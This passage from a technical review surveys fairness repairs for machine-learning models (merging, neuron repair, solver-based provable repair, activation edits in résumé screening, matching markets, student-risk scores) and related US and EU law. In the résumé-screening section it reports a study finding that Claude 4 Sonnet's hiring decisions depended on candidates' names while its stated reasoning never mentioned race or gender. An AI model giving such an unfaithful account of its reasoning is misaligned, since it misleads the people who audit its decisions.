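*FairMerging*, a 2026 conference paper, addresses the opposite concern, that merging can widen gaps between subgroups even when average accuracy is preserved. It bounds this effect in terms of how far merging moves the weights from a target model and how unevenly that movement affects the groups' losses. The proposed method first makes the target model less sensitive to weight changes, then chooses the merging coefficients to account for fairness. It reduced unfairness substantially across several datasets while keeping accuracy competitive.

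### Small subgroups and the number of training runs

The hate-speech data contain 2,057 texts about women, 148 about trans women and 114 about non-binary people. With four passes through the data and 16 texts per step, fine-tuning takes at most 514 steps for women and about 29 for non-binary people. The vector for women is therefore likely to be much longer, and it will dominate the merge if all the vectors are scaled by the same coefficient.

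Small groups also make the results hard to measure. Even if all 114 texts about non-binary people were available for testing, a measured rate near 50% would have a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. The actual error is larger because some of those texts were used for training, and it is larger still for true-positive rates, which use only the hateful texts.

Every vector requires a training run. Because the subgroups divide the data between them, seven short runs process about as many texts as one full fine-tuning run, so merging saves no training at the start. The owner must also store seven vectors, each as large as the model, but can later try a new λ without further training. All the experiments together took about 30 GPU hours, so computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle for models of this size.

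### Speakers who belong to several groups

Merging by gender and by race separately can miss people who are badly served because of both. Bravo-Bravo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InterCorrect*, tested a correction for this in a speech recogniser. They edited only the small connector between its audio network and its language model:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the connector for each of 18 groups, defined by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic background or first language, and merge the copies.
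2. Find the worst-served group in each category and pair these groups across categories.
3. For each pair, merge the two groups' connectors, fine-tune the result on speakers who belong to both groups, and record the change as a correction vector.
4. Add a weighted sum of the corrections to the connector from step 1, favouring pairs for which merging had raised the error rate most.

Before any merging, the word error rate was 7.38%. The table shows the rate after step 1 and after adding corrections. The TIES merging method discards small changes, chooses one sign for each weight, and combines only the changes with that sign. Breadcrumbs discards the largest and smallest changes.

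| Merging method | Groups merged | With random pairs corrected | With worst-served pairs corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 6.38% | 6.40% | 6.32% |
| TIES | 6.42% | 6.48% | 5.13% |
| Breadcrumbs | 6.77% | 6.44% | 5.75% |

With TIES, the control with random pairs shows that the choice of pairs mattered and that further fine-tuning alone was not enough. The first drop, from 7.38% to about 6.4%, has no such control. Each recording belongs to one group in every category, so it goes through fine-tuning five more times, and the same amount of extra training on all groups' data together might have helped as much.

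The most accurate version, TIES with the worst-served pairs, widened the gaps by age and by socioeconomic background. The average error rate fell from 7.07% to 4.71% across age groups and from 7.08% to 5.33% across socioeconomic groups, so this was not levelling down. In both categories, the lowest error rate must have fallen by more than the highest, if the highest fell at all. The edit could still be an improvement by the minimum-rate standard of Mittelstadt and colleagues, but Bravo-Bravo and colleagues publish only averages within each category, so readers can't check whether the worst-served group's error rate fell.

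### Subtracting an unwanted vector

Task arithmetic can also start from deliberately biased training. *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (2024) fine-tunes a model on biased text and subtracts the resulting vector. Shirafuji, Saito and Kimura (2025), in *An Empirical Survey of Model Merging Algorithms for Social Bias Mitigation*, tested seven versions of this idea on 13 language models. They trained each model on stereotyped sentences from StereoSet to get biased weights θ_b, reversed the change to get 2θ₀ − θ_b, and merged the reversed model with the original. Apart from a rescaling step, the simplest merge subtracts a fraction α of the bias vector:

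(1 − α)θ₀ + α(2θ₀ − θ_b) = θ₀ − α(θ_b − θ₀)

Larger reductions in stereotype scores generally came with lower accuracy on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests. With α = 0.5, simple subtraction lowered average accuracy on one reading test from 85.4% to 82.3%, while TIES lowered it to 21.4%. Four of the seven methods cut the average SuperGLUE score by more than 10%.

The set-up may have caused some of these failures. TIES and two other methods produced identical scores on all eight tests at α = 0.1 and α = 0.5, so changing α probably had no effect on them. Shirafuji and colleagues recommend SLERP, which follows a curved path between the two models, with α between 0.2 and 0.3. They say in their discussion that SLERP reduces bias less than simple subtraction at those values, but in their conclusion they say it reduces bias more.

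Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) also found that newer merging methods usually made large language models worse and that only task arithmetic reliably improved them. TIES did well in the speech recogniser, but there it merged only the small connector.

In *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tried subtraction where one party has the task data and another has the group labels. The second party trains a LoRA adapter to predict the sensitive attribute and shares only the adapter. The first party subtracts it from the model by reversing the sign of one of the adapter's two thin matrices (reversing both would leave their product unchanged), then fine-tunes the model for its task.

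In tests on CelebA and UTKFace, subtraction brought no clear benefit, possibly because reversing a change does not necessarily erase information. If the adapter strengthens a signal for gender, subtracting too much of it can produce the same signal with the opposite sign, which later layers can use just as well. The fine-tuning that follows could also restore the signal. Kamalaruban and colleagues got better results by keeping the same adapter out of the model and penalising overlap with it while training the task adapter. This consistently reduced bias and maintained or improved performance.

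## Repairs from software engineering, with and without guarantees

Software engineers usually fix a faulty program by finding the lines responsible and changing only those. Some researchers treat disparity in a neural network the same way, as a defect in particular neurons. A neuron here is one entry of a layer's activation and the row of weights that produces it. *FairFLRep* (2025) describes the two usual steps as fault localisation, which identifies the weights that contribute most to unfair behaviour, and repair, which corrects them.

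### Finding neurons and retraining them

*FairNeuron* (Gao, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) traces the path of neurons that contributes most to the output for each training example, and treats rarely used paths as suspect. Suppose 40 examples follow four paths, with 25, 10, 3 and 2 examples on each. If the threshold is 30% of the largest count, or 7.5, the method labels the five examples on the last two paths as biased. It then retrains the network, randomly switching off neurons only while it trains on those five. The method doesn't use demographic groups, so it may label an example as biased only because the person is unusual.

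On COMPAS, Gao and colleagues report that the parity gap fell from 0.341 to 0.013 while accuracy rose from 62.1% to 79.9%. Such a large rise suggests that the original network was poorly trained. Selecting the same number of examples at random left a gap of 0.325, so how the examples were selected mattered in that test. But Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested FairNeuron on four tabular datasets in *RUNNER*, and on all four the equalized odds gap was larger than in an ordinary network.

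Their own method, RUNNER, scores each neuron by

(w × rate at which the gap rises with w)²

where w stands for the neuron's weights and the gap is the difference between the groups' average outputs. This estimates the squared change in the gap if the weights were zero. RUNNER doesn't delete the highest-scoring neurons. It trains the network with a penalty on the difference between the groups' average activations in those neurons, and selects the neurons again at each step. Every weight can change, so this is fine-tuning, and it uses the training data.

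As a control, the table includes a network trained on samples balanced by group but without the penalty. The odds gap is the sum of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates. The groups are men and women, except in COMPAS, where they are racial groups.

| Data and measure | Accuracy: ordinary, RUNNER | Gap: ordinary, balanced samples, RUNNER |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, parity | 85.0%, 83.8% | 0.170, 0.080, 0.048 |
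| COMPAS, parity | 65.5%, 64.9% | 0.174, 0.140, 0.006 |
| COMPAS, odds | 65.3%, 65.1% | 0.348, 0.156, 0.046 |
| Law School, odds | 84.1%, 67.1% | 0.024, 0.023, 0.018 |
| CelebA "attractive", parity | 78.0%, 76.6% | 0.450, 0.451, 0.215 |
| CelebA "attractive", odds | 71.8%, 78.1% | 0.496, 0.056, 0.050 |
| CelebA "wavy hair", parity | 78.3%, 77.1% | 0.250, 0.253, 0.239 |
| CelebA "wavy hair", odds | 70.1%, 73.3% | 0.219, 0.089, 0.078 |

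On COMPAS, RUNNER nearly closed the parity gap and lost only 0.6 points of accuracy. That loss is about 6% of the network's advantage over always predicting the same outcome, assuming 45% of defendants reoffended, as in ProPublica's data. On the CelebA photographs, balanced samples account for almost all of the improvement in equalized odds. The penalty made a clear difference only to parity on the "attractive" task.

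On Law School, accuracy fell by 17 points, while the gap changed by less than its standard deviation across runs. Li and colleagues describe the decline in performance as minor. They rely mainly on average precision, which measures how well the network ranks people and fell only from 0.925 to 0.908. Training on equal numbers from every combination of group and outcome probably made the network predict the rarer outcome too often, and a new decision threshold might recover much of the lost accuracy.

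It is less clear that locating particular neurons matters. On Adult, the gap fell from 0.053 when RUNNER penalised 5% of the neurons in each layer to 0.023 when it penalised 50%. The groups' average activations also differed almost as much in the second-highest fifth of neurons (0.070) as in the highest (0.076), so the disparity was not confined to a few neurons. It was more concentrated in the CelebA network. Penalising randomly chosen neurons would have tested this directly, but the study didn't include that comparison.

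### The smallest weight change that meets stated conditions

None of these methods guarantees a result. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) instead states the required outputs as conditions and uses a solver to find the smallest weight change that meets them.

The lender's network shows how this works. Its last layer has weights (0.1, 0.05). The first applicant's activation is (7, 2), for a score of 0.8, and the second's is (5, 0), for a score of 0.5. Suppose the lender wants the second applicant to reach the threshold of 0.6 while the first stays at 0.8. If a and b are the changes to the two weights, the problem is

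minimise |a| + |b| subject to 0.5 + 5a ≥ 0.6 and 7a + 2b = 0

The first condition requires a to be at least 0.02, and the second then sets b to −0.07. The new weights are (0.12, −0.02), and no smaller change works. Finding the smallest change is a linear programme, a type of problem that solvers handle quickly even with many thousands of unknowns.

If the lender also wanted to refuse someone with an activation of (10, 0), whose score is 1.0, it would need 1.0 + 10a < 0.6, which means a < −0.04. That contradicts the first condition, so the solver would report that no repair of this layer exists.

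A small change to the weights can still have large effects on other people. An applicant who earns $10,000 and has lived at one address for six years has an activation of (4, 5). The edit lowers this applicant's score from 0.65 to 0.38, which turns an approval into a refusal. Zuo and colleagues' SVD edit limits side effects more directly, because it minimises the change in outputs over the edit data rather than the change in weights.

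Earlier layers are harder to repair because changing one of their weights can switch a later neuron between zero and a positive value, so the output is no longer linear in the change. Sotoudeh and Thakur solve this by keeping two copies of the network. The original copy determines which neurons are switched on, and the edited copy computes their values. The output is then linear in the changes to any one layer of the edited copy. But the owner has to run both copies, so the result is no longer an ordinary network with new weights.

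For piecewise-linear networks, the method can also guarantee that conditions hold over a continuous range of inputs. It divides the range into regions where the network is linear and imposes the conditions at each region's corners. The number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs that can vary, so this approach suits ranges along one or two dimensions.

A linear programme could also close a gap between groups' average scores. Suppose the groups' average activations differ by (1, 2) and the weights are 0.1 and 0.05. The gap in average scores is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.2, and the smallest edit that removes it lowers the second weight by 0.1 and leaves the first unchanged. Limiting the gap in approvals is harder, because the solver has to track each person's yes-or-no approval separately.

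### Individual fairness and group gaps

Most solver-based repairs target individual fairness instead, which in these studies means that a network gives a person the same decision when only the sensitive attribute changes. For example, a woman and a man with otherwise identical records must both get the loan or both be refused.

A network can satisfy individual fairness perfectly and still have a large gap between groups. Suppose the lender has ten applicants from each group, all earning $40,000. Eight in group A and three in group B have lived at their address for six years, and the rest for two years. The network approves the six-year residents and refuses the others, so the approval rates are 80% and 30%, a parity gap of 50 percentage points. Group is not an input, so changing an applicant's group never changes the decision, and individual fairness holds for every possible applicant.

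Real data contain similar clues. The Adult dataset records whether a person is a husband or a wife, so a network could favour husbands without using the gender column.

Equal group rates don't guarantee individual fairness either. A lender can equalise approval rates by setting a separate threshold for each group, but two applicants with the same score may then get different decisions because they belong to different groups.

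### PROF's four steps

Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, introduce PROF, which guarantees individual fairness around a chosen set of people. Their tests use 100 training examples as this repair set. Each example has a neighbourhood, which contains every version of that person with a different value of the sensitive attribute. PROF then works as follows:

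1. For each neighbourhood, compute a lower and an upper bound on every number that enters the last layer.
2. Fine-tune the earlier layers for 200 gradient steps to narrow these ranges, while also training on up to 500 labelled examples to preserve accuracy.
3. Compute tighter bounds that keep track of how the numbers vary together.
4. Solve for the smallest change to the last layer that gives each neighbourhood a single decision.

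An example in the paper shows why the third step matters. Two neurons compute x₁ + 6x₂ and x₁ − 6x₂, where x₁ ranges from 0 to 8 and x₂ from −1 to 1. The layer replaces negative results with zero, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 14. The network's score is 1 minus 0.1 times their sum, and a negative score means refusal.

The two neurons' outputs never sum to more than 16, because the first reaches 14 only when x₂ is 1 and the second only when x₂ is −1. Bounding each neuron separately allows a sum of 28 and a score of −1.8. Linked bounds, which keep both neurons' dependence on x₁ and x₂, lower the limit to 19.6. To keep every score at zero or above, the last layer's weights must change by a total of 0.129 with separate bounds and 0.098 with linked bounds. With exact bounds, 0.075 would be enough.

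The fourth step needs a mixed-integer programme, a linear programme in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For each neighbourhood, a variable equal to 0 or 1 determines whether the scores must all be negative or all be zero or above. The worst-case score depends on unknown weights multiplied by unknown activations, which a linear programme cannot handle directly. PROF uses linear programming duality, a standard result, to replace the worst case with an equivalent set of linear conditions.

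Mixed-integer programmes can take exponential time to solve in the worst case, but Vidal and Ferry report that solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware. PROF also needs only one whole-number variable per repair example, regardless of the network's size.

### What the proof covers

Ma and colleagues prove that any solution gives a single decision throughout each of the 100 neighbourhoods. The proof does not cover people outside them or guarantee that the decisions are correct. Only the fine-tuning uses true outcomes, so the solver selects whichever decisions allow the smallest total weight change.

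Unlike the lender's conditions above, PROF's conditions can never contradict one another. Setting the last layer's weights to zero gives everybody the same decision, which satisfies every condition. An exact solution therefore always exists, so Ma and colleagues don't need a procedure for relaxing the conditions, and they describe none. A solver could still run out of time on a large problem.

They use "relaxed" for a wider definition of similarity, which makes the requirement stricter. In one test on Adult, two people count as similar if their weekly working hours differ by at most one. A man working 40 hours must then get the same decision as a woman working 41, who must get the same decision as a man working 42, and so on. A network that met this condition for every input could not use working hours at all. PROF can avoid this because it imposes the condition only around 100 people.

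### Results on four datasets

The networks come from two earlier studies of fairness verification. Ma and colleagues don't give the networks' sizes, but another repair study used networks from the same sources with between 10 and 900 neurons. The table shows the share of people in the full dataset for whom the network's decision depended on the sensitive attribute, and the network's accuracy on test data.

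| Data and attribute | Decision depends on attribute: before, after | Accuracy: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, gender | 1.80%, 0.00% | 73.9%, 72.1% |
| COMPAS, race | 8.77%, 0.00% | 73.9%, 72.5% |
| COMPAS, age | 44.86%, 0.49% | 73.9%, 70.3% |
| Adult, gender | 2.74%, 0.79% | 85.2%, 82.5% |
| Adult, race | 4.15%, 1.48% | 85.2%, 82.1% |
| Adult, age | 21.64%, 0.83% | 85.2%, 83.7% |
| German Credit, gender | 2.60%, 0.00% | 72.7%, 69.7% |
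| German Credit, age | 2.90%, 0.00% | 72.7%, 69.7% |
| Bank, age | 1.12%, 0.29% | 89.5%, 89.4% |

PROF removed every inconsistency in the repair sets, as its proof guarantees, and took 18 seconds on average. In the full data, the average share of people affected fell from 10.56% to 0.43%, and accuracy fell by 2.27 points. Fine-tuning on copies of each example with the attribute changed took about a second and lowered accuracy by 1.81 points, but left 4.13% of people affected.

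The proof applied to few people who needed it. On the bank data, the original network was inconsistent for only one of the 100 repair examples. Most of the improvement was among people outside the repair set and may come largely from the fine-tuning in the second step, but the study doesn't report these rates for that step alone.

Random checks can also miss remaining problems. On the Adult dataset with race as the attribute, a search tool designed to find inconsistent decisions found 26% fewer in the repaired network than in the original. Across all settings, four such tools found between 84% and 95% fewer.

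### A simpler edit with a wider guarantee

When the sensitive attribute is an input column, a much simpler edit guarantees individual fairness for everyone. The owner sets the corresponding column of the first weight matrix to zero and adds a constant, so that the network treats every person as if they had the same value of the attribute. This edit needs no solver or edit data.

The table shows that changing gender could change the decision for only 2.74% of people on Adult. Treating everyone as one gender would therefore lower accuracy by at most 2.74 points, even if every changed decision had been correct. PROF lost 2.74 points and still left 0.79% of people with decisions that could change with gender. On German Credit, the limits are 2.60 points for gender and 2.90 for age, and PROF lost 3.00 points in each case. These comparisons are approximate because the shares describe the full data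 and the accuracies describe the test data.

Ma and colleagues don't include this edit among their baselines. PROF is more clearly useful when the simple edit cannot work, such as when people with slightly different working hours must also get the same decision. Neither method is designed to narrow gaps in group approval rates, and Ma and colleagues don't report those rates in their tests of PROF.

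### Repairing until a solver finds no counterexample

Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*, aim for a guarantee over all possible inputs. Their method, FaVeR, uses a solver to search for a counterexample, meaning two similar people who have different sensitive attributes and receive different decisions. It finds the neurons whose activations differ most between the two and adjusts their weights, starting from the last layer. It undoes any adjustment that reduces accuracy too much, then searches for another counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the network is fair by this definition for every input, but the process is not guaranteed to reach that point.

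FaVeR did so for all 26 networks in the tests, three of which needed no repair, and took from under a second to 140 seconds. Accuracy fell by at most 2.3 points. On the bank data, an earlier solver-based method, REGLO, reduced average accuracy from 88.1% to 27.9%, while FaVeR reduced it to 87.1%.

Some of these repairs may have left the networks useless. All five German Credit networks ended with 69.33% accuracy and complete agreement among similar people. One had the same figures before repair. The most likely explanation is that they all give every applicant the same answer. Four of the five bank networks also ended with identical accuracy, 86.88%, and almost complete agreement.

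The update rule may contribute to this. As printed, it subtracts a multiple of each weight's absolute value, which shrinks positive weights and makes negative ones more negative. Inputs from earlier layers are never negative in these networks, so the change to a later neuron's weights can only lower its output, for any applicant. Fayyazi and colleagues report the small drop in accuracy as a success, but a network that approves everyone also passes their fairness test. The share of applicants each repaired network approves would show whether it still distinguishes between them.

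## Edits tested in hiring, matching and purchased software

PROF and FaVeR check whether a decision changes when only the sensitive attribute in a person's record changes. Researchers test hiring models similarly, by putting different names on the same résumé. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that the result depends heavily on the rest of the prompt.

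### Résumé screening with realistic prompts

Researchers changed the names on 111 real résumés of information technology workers to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, then asked language models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, otherwise identical candidates had nearly equal interview rates, and the racial gap was about 2 percentage points or less in the four open models tested.

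Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location, text from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. With details about Meta, three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps persisted after the researchers removed all the diversity language from Meta's text.

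Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the top-10% instruction brought it back. Reading the reasoning did not help detect the gap, since Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the name for 63 résumés but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An owner who tests only with bare prompts may see no gap before an edit, and in that case cannot tell whether the edit works.

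Deleting names is not enough to hide gender either. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) removed names, pronouns and other signs of gender from 1,112 applications to a master's programme. Given a random man and a random woman, a classifier using a language model's numerical summaries of the texts still ranked the man as more likely to be male 81% of the time.

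### Moving activations to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks computed their edit from short invented scenarios about hiring, credit and similar decisions, not from the résumés. At each layer of the model, the method works as follows:

1. Average the activations for each group and take the difference between the two averages.
2. Divide each entry of the difference by that entry's standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction u.
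3. Find b, the midpoint between the groups' average positions along u.
4. While the model runs, move every token's activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (uᵀv − b)u

The method uses one direction for race and another for gender and subtracts both corrections. An earlier version moved activations to zero instead of to the midpoint and left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

*LEACE* makes the groups' average activations equal, but this edit generally does not, because step 2 tilts u away from the difference in averages. For example, if the averages differ by (2, 2) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, then u points along (2, 1), and the averages still differ by (−0.4, 0.8) after the edit. Because the edit has no such guarantee, the evidence for it is its test results.

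The gaps that remained after the edit were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The researchers had computed the edit from explicit statements of race and from names, but it also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as Howard's or Georgetown's.

Accuracy on the MMLU exam fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 in Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. The 3.7-point loss is about 8% of Gemma 3 12B's advantage over guessing. In settings where the models had shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

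These figures don't measure whether the edited models choose better employees, because nobody knows how the candidates would have performed. The prompts also usually lacked a detailed job description. Equal treatment of matched résumés is a form of individual fairness, so interview rates among real applicants could still differ between groups.

### Whether the hiring edit fits into the weights

The correction has the same form as linear concept removal, which an owner can sometimes build into a single weight matrix. That cannot be done exactly in these models, because the edit uses different directions at each layer and acts on the running vector, which many matrices add to. An owner could instead store the correction as an extra step between layers. This would need no group labels when the model is used, but it would change the model's structure.

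A simpler version, with one set of directions for the whole model, could be built into the token table and the existing matrices that write to the running vector. It would still be approximate in the Gemma models, because they rescale each layer's output before adding it to that vector. Karvonen and Marks did not test this version.

An edit covers only the groups used to compute it, so one computed for race and gender may leave a disparity by age. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Each model chose between pairs of invented candidates for 76 occupations. Post-trained models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten.

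Bone and colleagues also found that post-training makes different models' decisions more alike. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. This is partly because the models became better at recognising strong candidates. But when many employers rely on similar models, an applicant whom one model undervalues has fewer chances elsewhere. A faulty edit to a popular model would also affect all its users at once.

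### One linear step in a matching market

Schools often cannot decide on each applicant separately, as employers can when screening résumés, because a place given to one applicant is unavailable to others. Many admissions systems use deferred acceptance, in which applicants apply to their first choice and each school provisionally keeps those it ranks highest. Rejected applicants then apply to their next choice, and the process repeats until there are no new applications.

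Small changes in scores can then have large effects. Suppose three applicants score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.79, and all rank the three available places in the same order. Raising the lowest score to 0.81 swaps the places of the last two applicants, and raising it to 0.91 changes all three applicants' places.

Singh and Prasad (2026), in *When Is a Cheap Fairness Edit Safe?*, studied an edit for such systems. An encoder turns each applicant and each opportunity into a vector, and a scorer compares the two vectors. The edit multiplies the applicants' vectors by

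T = R⁻¹(I − γuuᵀ)R

Here R rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, and u is the direction between the groups' averages after that rescaling. The strength γ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which deletes the direction and is a form of linear concept removal.

Singh and Prasad apply T while the system runs. One of the encoders they tested ends with a weight matrix. When the applicants' encoder has this form, an owner can get the same result by multiplying that matrix and any constant added after it by T.

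### When the edit helped and when it did harm

In one set of simulated markets with 400 applicants, demographic group was almost unrelated to merit but strongly biased the scores. The edit closed 61% of the gap between groups in the average quality of the places they received. It also raised the total value of the matches by 2.4%, because the bias had been matching applicants to the wrong places.

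In another set, where group membership was closely related to merit and caused little bias, Singh and Prasad found no edit that closed enough of the gap without losing too much of the matches' value. The direction of a change matters more than its size. In a separate test, random changes of the same size lost only about a fifth as much value as removing the group direction.

They propose a screen to tell these cases apart before deployment:

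1. Count the pairs of applicants whom the opportunities do not all rank in the same order. If they make up more than 55% of pairs at any edit strength, the market is out of scope.
2. Run the matching at several strengths, and measure the gap closed and the value kept. Value here means the improvement over a random matching.
3. Pass the edit if some strength closes at least 40% of the gap and keeps at least 90% of the value. Otherwise reject it.

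The screen gave the expected result in all 30 invented test markets, but this was an easy test because they came from the same generator as the markets used to set the thresholds. The result also depends on market size. The screen rejected the edit in all ten merit-related markets with 200 applicants, but classified 22 of the 30 with 400 applicants as out of scope.

Results on more realistic data depended on the encoder. The law school and Brazilian exam markets combine real applicants with invented opportunities, and the third market uses ratings from a speed-dating experiment. Matrix factorisation computes its vectors directly from the table of past scores or ratings.

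| Market | Matrix factorisation | Two trained neural encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Law school | 0% pass, 90% rejected, 10% out of scope | all out of scope |
| Brazilian exam | 70% pass, 30% rejected | all out of scope |
| Speed dating | 100% pass | all out of scope |

No edit to a trained neural network passed the screen. Singh and Prasad suggest that the architecture is responsible, but the training objective is another possible cause. Both networks learned only from comparisons between two opportunities for the same applicant, so nothing in their training made them rank applicants consistently across opportunities, which the first step checks for. Training the same networks with a different objective would distinguish between the two explanations.

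Singh and Prasad also prove limits on how much value the edit can lose when every opportunity ranks applicants in the same order. The main limit was too loose to be useful because it exceeded the difference between the best and worst possible matchings in every test. A second limit, which holds with 95% probability under an extra assumption, was informative in 69% of cases in the first kind of market and 87% in the second. None of the realistic markets met the conditions for either limit.

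A simple output adjustment, which gives each group's scores the same average and spread, closed 97% of the gap in the first kind of market and still raised the matches' value by 1.2%. The screen selects the weakest edit that meets its targets, so the two methods were not compared at equal strength. But applying the adjustment requires knowing every applicant's group, which is unnecessary for the edit once it has been computed.

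### Student warnings from a sealed model

A court that buys recidivism software may be able to edit the model's weights even if it cannot get the training data, but many buyers get only scores. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied a buyer in this second position, a public college in Ontario. The college's purchased system predicts which new students will not complete their programmes, and advisers contact the students it flags.

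McConvey and colleagues could not test the operational system, so they trained a replica on the college's records. The replica's error rates may differ from the real system's. They treated the replica as a black box, but the edits described in earlier sections would not apply to it even with full access, because it combines many decision trees and has no weight matrices.

They tested six output adjustments on 42,138 student records, correcting for age, gender and residency separately. A favourable prediction can harm a struggling student, because advisers do not call students whom the system expects to succeed. The table shows the percentage of students in each group who were predicted to succeed but did not. It omits a method that trained a separate correction for each group, because that method changed almost nothing.

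| Adjustment | Under 25 | 25–35 | Over 35 | Women | Men | Domestic | International |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 62.1 | 66.8 | 56.1 | 40.6 | 43.8 | 56.3 |
| One new threshold for everyone | 49.0 | 67.3 | 71.0 | 60.9 | 45.0 | 49.9 | 56.4 |
| Reject option | 36.0 | 55.9 | 63.0 | 49.6 | 34.1 | 38.4 | 58.2 |
| Flipping by bias score | 42.9 | 62.1 | 66.8 | 83.7 | 73.4 | 43.8 | 55.1 |
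| Correction from a second model | 42.9 | 62.1 | 66.8 | 56.1 | 40.6 | 43.8 | 77.3 |
| Threshold for each group, about half predicted to succeed | 12.1 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 12.1 | 11.8 | 16.4 | 8.7 |

Error rates rose most for struggling men and women. Flipping predictions by bias score brought the true-positive rates almost level, at 99.8% for women and 99.5% for men, by predicting success for nearly everyone. The system then missed 84% of struggling women, up from 56%, and 73% of struggling men, up from 41%. McConvey and colleagues call this kind of result fairness theatre, because the measured gap closes while more students go without help.

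When applied to residency, the correction from a second model changed 706 predictions, all for international students, because the implementation assumed that the smaller group was the disadvantaged one. The system already predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic ones, so the correction widened the gap. Reject option classification had the same flaw. When McConvey and colleagues set it to favour domestic students instead, the gap in predicted success fell from 16.1 to 8.6 points, but the system missed half of all struggling domestic students.

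Setting a separate threshold for each group reduced missed cases in every group, but it wrongly flagged half of the international students who went on to succeed, up from 2%. It flagged about half of all students, so at a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

The published rates imply that about 84% of international students and 66% of domestic students in the test data succeeded, so statistical parity was a poor target. A weight edit with the same target, or the same mistaken idea of who needed help, would have had the same problem. So would an edit for the students whose gender the college recorded as unknown. The test data included 42 of these students, and 18 succeeded. The unadjusted system correctly predicted success for 12 of those 18, and one more correct prediction would raise that share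 by nearly six percentage points.

McConvey and colleagues recommend contracts that require regular audits and entitle the buyer to have the model retrained. If the model is a neural network, the contract could also require the supplier to compute a weight edit from the buyer's records.

### Group labels and unlawful balancing in the United States

An edit that reduces disparity may still be unlawful. In American law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group, and disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms one group more without adequate justification. A model's owner who uses race labels to correct a disparity risks a claim of disparate treatment, but leaving it in place risks a claim of disparate impact.

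The leading case on the second risk is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), which struck down race-conscious admissions at two universities. Isley and colleagues warn that removing group information from a model's internal representations might be illegal racial or gender "balancing" under that ruling. They prove that if the representations contain no information about group, every selection rule based on them selects each group in proportion to its share of applicants. This penalises women if those in the pool are better qualified on average.

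That proof requires complete removal. An edit that only equalises averages, or moves them closer together, does not guarantee equal selection rates, although Isley and colleagues expect even partial removal to make the rates more equal.

They also cite two 2023 appeals court decisions that suggest the opposite, *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* and *Boston Parent Coalition v. School Committee*. Both upheld school admissions plans that did not consider any applicant's race, though challengers argued that the plans were meant to change the racial mix. An edited network also applies the same rule to everyone, but that rule is computed using individual people's recorded race. None of the three rulings concerned an edited model, so they do not settle the question.

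Group-specific thresholds are harder to defend, since two applicants with the same score can get different decisions solely because of their race. For employment tests, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly prohibits adjusting scores or using different cutoffs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also prohibits "otherwise" altering test results on those grounds, and a challenger could argue that this covers a weight edit. The model's owner could reply that the edit changes the test for everyone before anyone takes it.

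The purpose of the edit may also matter. Karvonen and Marks corrected models that judged the same résumé differently when the name changed, and this is close to the ordinary meaning of disparate treatment. An edit that removes this difference is easier to justify than one that aims for equal selection rates among applicants with different records.

The scope of the 2023 ruling is also in dispute. A Federalist Society article argues that the ruling affects many public and private institutions besides universities. Banks et al. (2026) warn that the Court's colour-blind reading of the Constitution could invalidate laws that require, or even permit, a response to unequal outcomes from AI. They want courts and legislators to strengthen disparate impact law, which the Trump administration opposes. As of late 2026, an American owner cannot assume that an edit is lawful just because the finished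 model never receives a group label.

Isley and colleagues propose a method that needs no group labels. Language models score each application on 396 criteria that admissions staff consider relevant, and a simple model learns from those scores alone. When the researchers biased the training scores against women, the method still admitted more women and stronger classes than the alternatives they tested. They did not test an edit that removes gender from the representations.

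### Sensitive data and bias correction in the European Union

European law is clearer about when an owner may use the labels. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the EU's AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases, process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. The article also lets providers and deployers of other AI systems and models do so.

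These categories include racial or ethnic origin and health, but not gender or age. An edit to reduce disparity between gender or age groups therefore needs only an ordinary legal basis for processing personal data.

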